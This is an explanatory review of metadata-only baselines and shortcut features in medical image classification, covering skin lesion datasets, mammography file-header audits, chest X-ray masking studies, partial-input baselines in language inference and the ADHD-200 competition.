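# Metadata-only models and shortcut features in medical image classification

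## What is being compared, and when a predictor counts as a shortcut

Medical image classification uses software to predict a diagnosis from an image, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of a mole. The software learns from thousands of images that doctors have labelled. Each image usually comes with a short record about the patient, and some researchers train a second classifier on the record alone to measure how well it can predict the diagnosis without the image. On some datasets, this second classifier scores close to the image classifier, and occasionally higher. Networks can estimate a patient's age and sex from the image itself, so a network that appears to recognise a disease may partly be recognising the kind of patient who tends to have it.

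*Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis, 2026) compares skin lesion classifiers on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier. Each photograph has one of seven diagnoses, ranging from ordinary mole (nevus) to melanoma, and comes with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body. A classifier given only those three facts was correct for 11% of the test lesions, compared with 88.6% for one given only the photograph and 92.6% for one given both.

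The three facts, which look nearly worthless on those figures, look more useful in *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification* (Sonuç, Saihood and colleagues, 2026). On the same collection, models given only these facts got 41% or 49% of the diagnoses right, depending on the type of classifier, while image-only models reached 90% and 93%. The difference between the two papers' metadata results comes largely from how each group trained and scored its models.

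### Inputs and models

Patient metadata are structured facts about the patient or lesion that are available without analysing the image: age, sex and anatomical site (the place on the body). Process metadata describe how staff delivered care or made the image, and include the hospital, scanner, department and order priority. Image-derived measurements are numbers that software or a clinician extracts from the image, such as lesion area. The remaining input is the image itself.

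In practice, patient metadata and process metadata are mixed together in one table. Thomas (2021), in *Combining Image Features and Patient Metadata to Enhance Transfer Learning*, prints the record of one lesion: age 55, female, lower extremity, and "histopathology", which means that a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis under a microscope. The "histopathology" entry is process metadata. Doctors tend to send a lesion to the laboratory when it worries them, so a model with access to this field could learn from the doctor's suspicion. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (2020) describes the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. Some of the networks in that entry received 14 numbers as input. Twelve encoded age, sex and anatomical site, and the other two were the size of the image file in bytes and the number of images of that patient in the data.

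Image-derived measurements cause more confusion, because papers often file them under "metadata". *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.70 for a model using "metadata alone" (AUC is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's seven fields include the lesion's colour, shape, size, pinkness and inflammation. Somebody had to look at the lesion to record these, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model could classify lesions without anyone looking at them. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) is stricter about what counts as metadata. In its data, the main radiological observation had a normalised mutual information of 0.77 with the fracture class (0 means no relation and 1 means that each determines the other). The researchers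 excluded it because it came from reading the X-ray. The strongest field they kept, bone type, scored 0.11.

A metadata-only model trains on the same labels and data split as the image model but receives no image. An image-only model receives only the image, and a multimodal model receives the image together with metadata or text. The measured gain from combining inputs depends on which model is the baseline. Pathirana and colleagues gained four percentage points by adding metadata to the image, and about 81 points by adding the image to the metadata. The second figure is the added value of the image, and many papers don't report enough to compute it. Thomas, for instance, compared six networks with and without metadata but trained no metadata-only model.

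### Scores and test sets

Plain accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, and it is inflated for any model that leans towards the most common diagnosis. Nevi make up 67% of HAM10000, so a program that answered "nevus" every time would score 67%, six times the accuracy of Pathirana and colleagues' metadata-only model. Their training method probably explains much of that low score. They showed the network rare diagnoses more often and penalised mistakes on them more heavily, which helps a network that has a photograph but pushes one with only three weak predictors away from answering "nevus". Melanomas make up 11% of their test set (222 of 2,014 lesions), which is about the model's accuracy, so the model may even have answered "melanoma" every time.

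The problem is worse where disease is rare. Melanomas make up 1.8% of the large 2020 collection from the SIIM-ISIC competition, so a program that always answers "benign" is right 98.2% of the time and finds no cancer. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class. With two classes, it is the average of sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). The baseline model in *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* (2026) had a sensitivity of 0.887 and a specificity of 0.643, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.765, compared with 0.5 for the always-benign program. Plain accuracy would rank the always-benign program higher, at 98.2% against about 65% for the baseline model.

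Chance-level balanced accuracy depends on the number of classes. The fracture study had four, so chance was 0.25, and a model given only the patient's sex scored exactly that. A model given all the permitted metadata reached 0.50, mostly because of the type of bone.

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, as the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose a model ranks patients by age alone, the two diseased patients are 70 and 50, and the two healthy ones are 60 and 30. The diseased patient is older in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC does not depend on a threshold or on the overall share of diseased cases, but a field such as the hospital can have an AUC above 0.5 merely because the disease is more common in one hospital than in another. With more than two diagnoses, researchers usually compute the AUC for each against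 the rest and take the average. A model can then rank well while often failing to put the right diagnosis first, which is how Sonuç and colleagues' metadata-only models had accuracies of 41% and 49% but AUCs of 0.79 and 0.84.

The 0.79 and 0.84 are rough values, because the paper's results don't match the test set it describes. Sonuç and colleagues describe a test set with the natural mix of diagnoses, including 1,005 nevi and only 18 dermatofibromas, a rare benign growth. They also report that their best model found every dermatofibroma and was right in 99.90% of the cases where it gave that diagnosis. With 18 such lesions, a single false alarm would lower that figure to 94.7%. The results fit a test set of about a thousand cases per diagnosis, in which most of the rare lesions would have to be altered copies with synthetic records. Random guessing among seven equally common diagnoses would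 be right 14% of the time, so the three facts still carried information.

Vivek and Ramesh (2025), in *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection*, avoided class imbalance by choosing equal numbers of melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, harmless growths that can look much like melanomas. Their metadata-only model had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.52, so it misclassified nearly half of the keratoses as melanoma. Its accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the image model and 0.875 for images and metadata combined. Adding metadata to the image model therefore corrected a net total of about ten of the 221 test lesions.

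All of these are in-distribution tests, because the test cases came from the same source as the training cases and any quirk of that source was present in both. An external test uses cases from a hospital, population or period that was absent from training. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) showed that results on the two kinds of test can differ widely. They blacked out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks on what was left. On PadChest images with the same masking, the networks still reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident shown images without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present. On X-rays from an American collection, the same networks' AUCs fell to 0.58 for effusion and 0.52 for pneumonia. Part of that drop may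 have occurred because the lungs were not masked in the American images. AUCs for networks trained on whole images also dropped, to 0.72 and 0.62, but stayed clearly above chance.

Sourget and colleagues also trained a simple model on birth year, sex and projection view, the direction in which the beam crossed the chest. Its AUC on PadChest ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Birth year and sex are patient metadata and projection view is process metadata, so these AUCs do not show how much of the model's performance comes from who the patients were and how much from how the hospital X-rayed them.

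### Risk factor or shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data through a link that may not hold where the model will be used. No field is a shortcut in itself, because this depends on where the model is used. Age, for example, can be a legitimate predictor. In the dermatoscopic images that *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines, most conditions are benign up to the age of 40, and malignant ones become much more frequent after 70. Dermatologists know the same pattern from practice, and ignoring it would make their diagnoses less accurate.

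The age curve of a dataset, however, reflects both biology and recruitment. If a team collects its cancers from a hospital clinic and its healthy cases from student volunteers, the curve becomes steeper than in any real population, and readers can't tell this from the table. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) also separate demographic differences that reflect physiology from imbalances caused by data collection. To study the imbalances, they built training sets with chosen proportions of men and women and of age groups, and tested on balanced sets.

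Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, deliberately created a recruitment effect. In their original chest X-ray data, patients with effusion averaged 51.3 years and patients without it 48.2. They then preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, until the gap was 11.2 years. This made the data less representative of the original patients, but the mean AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901 with no improvement to the images or the network. The networks' error rates also differed far more between younger and older patients than before.

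Whether a field is a risk factor or a shortcut therefore depends on two questions. Does the link hold where the model will be used? And does the task ask for the patient's overall risk, or for what the image shows? A little arithmetic shows why both matter. For a patient of known age,

odds of disease given image and age = odds given age × likelihood ratio of the image,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier such an image is among diseased than among healthy patients of that age. Suppose that 10% of 75-year-olds at a clinic have the disease (odds of 1 to 9) and 1% of 30-year-olds (1 to 99), and that an image has a likelihood ratio of 9. The older patient's risk becomes 50% and the younger patient's about 8%. If the task is to estimate risk, both answers are correct, and age belongs in the model. Now let the healthy cases in the training data be too young, so that half of its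 75-year-olds have the disease. The same image then yields a risk of 90% for a patient whose true risk is 50%.

If the task is to report what the image shows, the right answer is the same ratio of 9 for both patients. Using age in such a tool can do harm even if age is a sound predictor in every hospital, because a doctor who receives a risk of 50% that already includes age, and raises it because of the patient's age, has counted age twice.

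A network may also encode information that it doesn't use to make its predictions. Brown and colleagues added a second output to their networks that predicts age, and varied its training signal to change how much information about age the networks encoded. In the X-ray data with the exaggerated age gap, networks that encoded more age information performed more unequally across age groups. In the dermatology data, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. But changing the amount of age information made no systematic difference to that inequality, so a shortcut through age was probably not the cause. Brown and colleagues count the effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes performance less equal without improving it much, which is a narrower definition than the one above.

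### Partial-input baselines

The metadata-only model is a medical version of an older check, the partial-input baseline, in which a model isn't given the input that is supposed to matter. The check became common in natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Paid workers had written the hypotheses, and they often used negation to write contradictions. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is *not* taking money for them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, describes a simple word-counting model that never saw the premise. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, compared with about a third for random guessing among the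 three answers. Visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about a photograph, had a similar weakness. "Yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana, whatever the photograph shows. Text-only tests of today's vision-language models apply the same check.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure, which is to keep one part of the input, remove the rest from both the training and test sets, then train a new model from scratch and test it. They also showed that a poor result does little to show that a dataset has no shortcuts. They built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together revealed the label, so a model given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding them, but a model given only one could do no better than guess. Real data had milder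 versions of this flaw. On SNLI, their own hypothesis-only model reached 70.1%, already above the older model's 67%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%, although the noun would seldom help a human reader.

A partial-input score is therefore only a lower bound on the information available. A stronger classifier may extract more from the same fields, as Sonuç and colleagues' second one did, and some clues are informative only in combination with the image. The 11% from Pathirana and colleagues is also a lower bound, so this low score does not show that age, sex and anatomical site are uninformative about a lesion.

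A high score from a partial-input model does not prove that a model given the full input uses the same information. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70% on SNLI and their full model 91%. They then took examples that a shallow model had got right and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl sitting on an ox as it carried her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that she was riding her ox in a desert true. Across 600 such edits, the full model was right more than 70% of the time for every kind of change except those that made a previously undetermined hypothesis follow from the context, where it scored 42%. A word-counting model that read both sentences scored 16%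 on the SNLI half of the edits, so the full model was doing more than matching words.

The same kind of test can also confirm the suspicion. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied programs that outline lesions with the help of a short caption. In the colonoscopy captions, the words "small", "medium" and "large" came from the same outline that later served as the answer. The captions alone explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion area on six of seven test sets. This is a strong partial-input result, but it doesn't show what the programs did with the captions, so the researchers edited them piece by piece. Replacing "polyp" with "rock" made no difference. Keeping only the size word for colonoscopy images, or only the phrase naming the affected parts of the lung for chest X-rays, recovered 84% to 98% of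 the benefit of the full caption.

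## How age, hospital and missing fields come to predict the diagnosis

Metadata predict a diagnosis when they differ between diseased and healthy cases. Two short formulas convert the size of that difference into an AUC without a classifier or images, so a reader can often estimate a metadata-only model's AUC from a paper's table of patient characteristics.

### From a table of patients to an AUC

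Start with a yes/no field. Let p be the share of diseased patients who have it and q the share of healthy patients who do, and draw one patient from each group at random. With probability p(1 − q) only the diseased patient has the field, and the pair is in the right order. With probability q(1 − p) only the healthy patient has it, and the order is wrong. All other pairs are ties, which count as half. The terms in pq cancel, leaving

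AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

This is also the balanced accuracy of the rule that everyone with the field is diseased.

Suppose a dataset pools two hospitals. Hospital A contributes 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, and hospital B contributes 50 diseased and 950 healthy. Of the 550 diseased patients, 90.9% come from A, compared with 34.5% of the 1,450 healthy ones, so predicting the diagnosis from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.78. The field can't distinguish diseased from healthy patients within either hospital, because every patient in a hospital has the same value.

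An image model can pick up the same information. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.70 inside each hospital, and also recognises images from A, perhaps by traces of the scanner, and scores all of them above all images from B. The data contain 550 × 1,450 = 797,500 pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient:

| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Right by hospital alone (ties count half) | Right by the image model |
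|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 250,000 | 125,000 | 175,000 |
| A | B | 475,000 | 475,000 | 475,000 |
| B | A | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 47,500 | 23,750 | 33,250 |
| All | All | 797,500 | 623,750 (AUC 0.78) | 683,250 (AUC 0.86) |

In six pairs out of ten, the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and both models rank all of these pairs correctly. If the network's scores did not depend on the hospital, its AUC on the pooled data would be 0.70. Recognising the hospital therefore adds 0.16 to the AUC without improving the ranking of patients within either hospital.

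In the same example, the image model has an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital and the metadata-only model has 0.50, so the image does carry information about the disease. Only separate AUCs for each hospital show this, because the gap with the hospitals combined is just 0.08, which might suggest that the image adds little.

Age takes many values, so it needs a different formula. Suppose ages in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and let d be the gap between the two mean ages, measured in standard deviations. The age difference between a random diseased and a random healthy patient then follows a bell curve too, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two ages add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

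AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A gap of half a standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.64, a gap of one gives 0.76 and a gap of two gives 0.92.

Patient selection can widen the age gap. In Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, dropping some patients widened it from 3.1 to 11.2 years. Assuming a standard deviation of about 17 years in each group, the AUC of age alone rose from about 0.55 to about 0.68. The formula fails when a disease is common among both the very young and the very old, because the two groups can then have the same mean age even though age is informative. In that case, a flexible classifier will do better than the formula predicts.

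### Pooled collections and the file-header audit

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) closely resembles the two-hospital example. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, counted 1,872 breasts in its label file. The database has two parts, D1 and D2, and each patient's identifier begins with the name of the part. D1 has 563 malignant and 544 benign breasts, so 50.9% are malignant. D2 has 753 malignant and 12 benign breasts, so 98.4% are malignant. D2 therefore holds 57.2% of all malignant breasts and 2.2% of the benign ones, and the first formula gives 0.775, the AUC the audit reports for the prefix alone. CMMD's creators documented the two parts, one with biopsy results for benign and malignant lesions and one with known molecular subtypes of tumour. The problem arises when a researcher merges them and ignores the difference.

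Before comparing quantum with ordinary machine learning on breast images, the team ran an audit to check whether the labels could be predicted from something other than the breast. They trained several models on deliberately limited inputs. One received only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image file. Another received four summary statistics of sharpness and contrast, computed after shrinking all images to a common size. A third model's only input was which part of the collection each case came from. All used the same standard classifier, built from decision trees, with default settings.

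None of these inputs should contain a diagnosis, so each model should have an AUC of about 0.50. If one exceeds 0.60, training stops until somebody has investigated the dataset. An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 0.36 standard deviations under the age formula, so the check detects fairly small differences. Chance seldom triggers it, at least in these data, where repeating the split 20 times gave a standard deviation of at most 0.022 for the checks that scored near 0.50.

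On CMMD, image dimensions scored exactly 0.50 because all the files have the same dimensions. The sharpness and contrast statistics scored 0.63, and the team traced this to the dataset's two parts. When the team kept only D1, the same statistics fell to 0.58 and the dataset passed. The team later tested the serial number in the patient identifier, which reached an AUC of 0.993 on D1. The label file lists patients in long runs of one diagnosis. Three successive tenths of the list contain no cancers, and the last two tenths are almost all cancers. A network cannot read a serial number from a mammogram, and the team did not test whether anything in the images changes along the list. The result matters mainly to anyone who gives identifiers or record order to a model, but it also shows that a dataset can pass the planned checks and still contain metadata that strongly predicts the diagnosis.

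The results for all six collections vary widely:

| Collection | Input to the check | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | image dimensions | 0.979 |
| KAU-BCMD, public copy, resized | sharpness and contrast | 0.847 |
| CMMD, both parts | identifier prefix | 0.775 |
| CMMD, D1 only | sharpness and contrast | 0.581 |
| CBIS-DDSM | image dimensions | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | image dimensions | 0.573 |
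| M-SYNTH, simulated images | whole-image statistics | 0.507 |
| INbreast | image dimensions | 0.486 |

KAU-BCMD, from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, is the extreme case. Its labels are radiologists' ratings, and the normal and suspicious mammograms have no image sizes in common, probably because someone exported the two groups separately. Researchers usually resize images before training, which removes the size difference but leaves a difference in sharpness that still predicts the label with a score of 0.847.

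The failure of CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned films, is much less certain. It is based on an average over 20 splits, which the team chose after seeing the results. On the official test sets for the collection's two halves, the scores were 0.56 and 0.59, both below the limit. The films are also cropped to the breast, so image size may partly reflect breast size. The three collections that passed each went through only one or two checks.

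Toufah and colleagues did not train image models with and without these clues, so the audit shows what information is available but not how much of it a network would use. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have a patent pending on checking model inputs. They have released the code and result tables, and the figure for the CMMD prefix follows from four counts that anyone can verify.

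Age alone reached an AUC of 0.683 on CMMD, equivalent to a gap of two thirds of a standard deviation between the mean ages of the benign and malignant groups. The audit reports this figure but never stops a study because of it, on the grounds that it reflects the population, since older women in a diagnostic clinic do have more cancer. The data partly support this view. Age still scored 0.674 within D1, so pooling the two parts of the dataset explains almost none of its predictive value. The remaining explanations are biology and recruitment, which a single AUC cannot separate. For a network trained on CMMD, 0.68 is a more useful baseline than 0.50.

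A field that predicts the diagnosis can mislead an image-only model only if the image reveals that field. *Data AUDIT* (2023) therefore measures both an attribute's "utility", which is how much it reveals about the label, and its "detectability", which is how well a network can predict it from the image. The detectability measurement controls for the label, since a network could otherwise guess a patient's hospital by recognising the disease that is common there. The CMMD serial number has high utility and unknown detectability, whereas the export history of the KAU-BCMD images probably scores high on both. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which presents a later version of the method, adds that an attribute with high scores on both may be a cause of the disease, in which case a model can legitimately use it. Someone who knows the disease therefore has to judge the attributes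 that the audit flags.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMA*, trained models to tell fungal from bacterial keratitis, an infection of the cornea, in 1,827 patients pooled from India and the United States. Of the Indian patients, 1,035 had fungal infections and 216 had bacterial ones. Of the American patients, 94 had fungal infections and 482 had bacterial ones. Guessing fungal for every Indian patient and bacterial for every American patient would therefore be right for 1,517 patients, or 83.0%. A network that received three kinds of eye photograph was right in 81.0% of cases, and one that also received the metadata was right in 83.5%.

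The photographs were still informative. Within each country, the image network's F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, averaged about 70% across the two infections, compared with about 45% for always giving the more common answer. The same network's F1 was 80% on the pooled data, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models may partly recognise the country from the lighting, the camera or the pattern of missing fields. Several examination findings are blank for about half of the American patients and for none of the Indian ones.

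### Blank fields and biopsies in PAD-UFES-20

A missing value can be as informative as a recorded one. In CMMD, the tumour's molecular subtype is recorded for 97.9% of D2 and for nobody in D1, so a model could tell the two parts apart just by checking whether the field is filled in. The clearest example in dermatology is PAD-UFES-20, a set of 2,298 smartphone photographs of skin lesions from a free treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The set covers three cancers and three conditions that count as benign (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020). Each photograph comes with up to 21 clinical fields, from age and anatomical site to whether the lesion itches and whether the patient's home has piped water.

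The label and the biopsy depend on each other. Up to three senior dermatologists examine each lesion. If they suspect a tumour, surgeons remove the lesion and a laboratory examines it. If they agree that it is harmless, Pacheco and colleagues explain, a biopsy is unnecessary and the dermatologists' opinion becomes the label. All 1,089 cancer photographs therefore show biopsied lesions. Among the benign conditions, the biopsied share is 24.4% for actinic keratosis (a scaly patch caused by the sun), 24.6% for nevi and 6.4% for seborrheic keratosis, or about 253 of 1,209 photographs in total. By the first formula, biopsy status alone has an AUC of 0.90 for cancer. It is process metadata, and a model that uses it is relying on whether experienced dermatologists were worried.

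In *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*, a laboratory confirmed every malignant lesion but only some of the benign ones, so a lesion without laboratory confirmation must be benign. The "histopathology" entry in HAM10000 could also help predict the diagnosis.

Researchers who notice the problem drop the biopsy column. Zhuo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GAMF-Net*, exclude it because of its close link to the confirmed diagnosis, and Wang and colleagues exclude it too. Most of the information remains in the data, however, because it is also in the blanks. Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, kept only the photographs with complete entries in 11 clinical fields. All 1,089 cancer photographs survived, but only 385 of the 1,209 benign ones did. Whether a record is complete thus has an AUC of

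1/2 + (1 − 0.318)/2 = 0.84.

At least 130 of the 385 complete benign records must belong to lesions that nobody biopsied, because there are only about 253 photographs of biopsied benign lesions. Rocha and Krohling's statement that only biopsied lesions had complete data therefore can't be exact. The link between completeness and cancer holds regardless, since it follows directly from the counts.

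A second calculation, from counts of lesions, also gives an AUC of 0.84. Wang and colleagues list how often each field is missing among 1,891 distinct lesions. (Pacheco and colleagues counted 1,641, and errors in the lesion identifiers may explain the difference.) Age and anatomical site are never missing, and itching and bleeding hardly ever are. But eleven fields, including sex, smoking, skin type, history of cancer and the lesion's two diameters, are each missing for 712 lesions, or 37.65%. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) independently counts the same 1,179 remaining lesions after dropping duplicates and patients with no recorded sex. In Rocha and Krohling's count, every cancer photograph has the patient's sex recorded, so all 712 lesions with a blank sex field must be benign. They make up 67% of the 1,058 benign lesions, which gives the AUC of 0.84.

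Eleven fields are blank in exactly the same records, which suggests that staff skipped that part of the questionnaire as a whole. Pacheco and colleagues attribute missing values to patients' answers during the appointment, but staff can still measure a lesion when a patient declines to answer. It seems more likely that staff completed the long form mainly for lesions they took seriously. If dermatologists form an opinion before the form is filled in, the blanks reflect the diagnosis.

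Models receive these blanks in several ways. Wang and colleagues turn them into sentences saying the value is unknown. Barua, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata*, encode an unanswered question as a row of zeros, a pattern that no answered question produces. Zhuo and colleagues add a flag for whether each field is present. Two of their ten fields are histories of cancer, which are missing at the same 37.65% rate as sex, so a flag for one of these fields may be nearly as informative as the biopsy column, which their model does not receive.

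None of these papers reports a model trained on the blanks alone, so the 0.84 is a calculation, and nobody has measured how much of that signal a network uses. An experiment by Barua and colleagues provides indirect but ambiguous evidence. They trained a network on photographs with the records as they stood, then blanked every field at test time. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.435, although a similar network trained with random blanks still reached 0.706 from the photograph alone. The empty fields evidently affected the first network's predictions, as they would if it had learned to associate blanks with benign diagnoses. But the drop could also have occurred simply because its training data contained no records without an age or an anatomical site. Counting how often it gave each diagnosis to the blanked cases would help to distinguish these explanations.

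The results of Zhuo and colleagues suggest a smaller effect. Giving their image model the two cancer histories, with the flags, raised its balanced accuracy over six diagnoses from 61.5% to 63.0%, a gain well within the variation between test sets. A clue that separates cancer from benign lesions is of limited use in telling one cancer from another, so the gain might be larger if the model only had to decide whether a lesion is malignant.

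Deleting incomplete records prevents a model from using missing fields to predict the diagnosis, but it also changes the mix of cases. In Rocha and Krohling's version, cancers make up 73.9% of the photographs, up from 47.4%, and the only benign lesions left are those with completed forms. These may well look more suspicious than the deleted ones. If so, the task is harder as well as less like the clinic's daily work.

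### Four causes, and which of them last

These figures have four causes: true differences in risk, the selection of cases, the pooling of sources and the habits of the people who record the data. An AUC of 0.78 could come from any of them, but the cause affects what happens when a model moves from the dataset to a clinic.

Associations that reflect true risk are the most likely to hold at another hospital. Older women have more breast cancer there too, so a model that has learned this will still rank patients by age better than chance. How much better depends on who the patients are. If a screening programme invites only women between 50 and 69, the mean ages of women with and without cancer are closer together and the AUC of age is lower, even if the risk at each age is unchanged. Location can also reflect true risk. Fungal keratitis is generally more common in hot climates, which probably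 explains some of the difference between the Indian and American patients.

Links between metadata and diagnosis that arise from how cases were selected last only as long as patients reach the model by the same route. Most patients in PAD-UFES-20 descend from European immigrants, and many have worked on farms in strong sun. Their dermatologists decided which lesions needed laboratory testing. *The Social Construction of Categorical Data* (Willem, 2025) combines experiments on this dataset with interviews of its creators. In the experiments, the effect of including a given field varied from one diagnosis to another. The interviews linked some of these effects to how the programme collected and published the data. For example, a link between piped water and skin cancer among these patients might reflect farm work and poverty, and there is no reason to expect it in a city clinic.

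Pooling patients from different hospitals can link hospital to diagnosis, but that link disappears when a model is used in a single hospital, because every patient there has the same hospital value. The network in the two-hospital example would drop from 0.86 to 0.70 in either A or B. It could do even worse in a third hospital if some scanners there resembled A's and their images received higher scores for no medical reason. The link would hold only if one system served both A and B and the share of diseased patients in each stayed the same. Even then, it would help only in deciding which hospital's patients to examine first, not in choosing among patients at the same hospital.

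Recording habits are the least dependable of the four because they can change without any change in the patients or the disease. They have already changed in Espírito Santo. *PRISM* describes an enlarged collection from the state, PAD-UFES-20+, with 16,318 samples gathered between 2019 and 2025. Staff no longer measured the lesions' diameters, and the pattern of missing entries for symptoms such as itching, bleeding and growth differed markedly from that in the original set. If a model had learned the original pattern, that pattern would no longer match new data, even from Espírito Santo.

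Barua and colleagues want their system to work where patients cannot answer every question and busy staff leave forms incomplete. If a model has learned from PAD-UFES-20 that an incomplete form means a harmless lesion, it will lower its estimate of cancer risk for those patients.

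## Open competitions: ADHD from brain scans and skin cancer from body photographs

Dataset audits show how much metadata can reveal about a diagnosis. Open competitions come closer to showing whether a good image model does better. The organisers publish labelled training cases, withhold the test labels and score each team's submission, so a team can't keep adjusting its model until it happens to fit the test labels. When many teams try different methods, a poor result for images is also less likely to be due to one team's mistake.

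Competitions have limits as evidence, though. Most test models on data from the same distribution as the training data, so shortcuts can raise a model's score too. Rankings also depend on the scoring rule and on luck. A model's rank doesn't show which of its inputs mattered, and finding out requires removing them one at a time and retraining the model.

### The ADHD entry that used no scans

In March 2011, *ADHD-200 Announces 2011 Global Competition* (Craddock, 2011) relayed a call for the best "imaging-based" program for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Eight research centres contributed the data. The training data covered 776 children and young people, 285 of them with ADHD, and the test data covered another 197. Each participant had a structural MRI scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, and a resting-state functional scan, which tracks changes in blood oxygen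 while the person lies still. The possible answers were control, combined-type ADHD and inattentive-type ADHD.

The most accurate of the 21 entries, at 62.52%, came from the University of Alberta and used no scans. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) describe it in *ADHD-200 Global Competition* as a logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability for each diagnosis. Its inputs were the centre, age, gender, handedness and three IQ scores. The best entry that used scans, from Johns Hopkins University, reached 60.51%, a difference of about four people out of the 195 scored. An accuracy near 60% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so this result isn't enough to tell which model was better.

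Always answering "control" would have been right for about 107 of the 195, or 54.9%. The organisers instead compared the entries with random guessing, whose accuracy they put at 33% or 38.75%, and wrote in *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012) that the teams had beaten chance "by a healthy margin". The average entry was right 49.8% of the time, which is worse than always answering "control". A member of the fourth-placed team gave its accuracy as 54.87%, exactly 107 out of 195, in a comment that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni reprinted in *more on the ADHD-200 competition results* (2011). The team had considered entering a model based on demographics alone, but the commenter had thought the idea preposterous.

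The Alberta team first tried dozens of scan-based models, testing each by tenfold cross-validation on the 668 training participants whose scans had passed quality checks. Controls made up 64.2% of this group. With three possible diagnoses, the best scan-based model was right 66.0% of the time and the best metadata-only model 69.0%. For separating ADHD from control, the figures were 70.7% and 75.0%.

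Overfitting was a large part of the problem. One preprocessed functional scan contained more than 70 million numbers. Even after the team condensed each scan to 200 features, some models classified their own training participants perfectly but did no better on new participants than labelling everyone a control. Seven metadata fields give a classifier far less opportunity to memorise people. The result therefore reflects the difficulty of learning from a few hundred scans with the methods of 2011 as much as it reflects what the scans contain.

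### What the centre and the IQ scores contributed

The organisers described the Alberta model as using age, sex, handedness and IQ, and much of the discussion that followed repeated this list. It leaves out the centre, which is process metadata and was one of the model's inputs. The percentages that Brown, Sidhu and colleagues publish for each centre convert into these counts:

| Centre | Training: control / ADHD | Test: control / ADHD |
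|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 116 / 78 | 27 / 24 |
| New York University | 91 / 97 | 12 / 29 |
| Pittsburgh | 66 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 58 / 20 | 8 / 3 |
| Washington University | 40 / 0 | none |
| Oregon | 36 / 28 | 28 / 6 |
| NeuroIMAGE | 22 / 16 | 14 / 11 |

The training counts cover the 668 participants with good scans. The test counts cover 171 people and leave out Brown University, which had no training cases and whose test diagnoses the organisers did not release.

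Pittsburgh and Washington University supplied only controls to the training set. Together they account for a quarter of all the controls, so knowing only whether a participant came from one of these two centres gives an AUC of 0.62, by the formula for yes/no fields. This information was nearly useless in the test set, because Washington University had no test participants and four of Pittsburgh's nine had ADHD.

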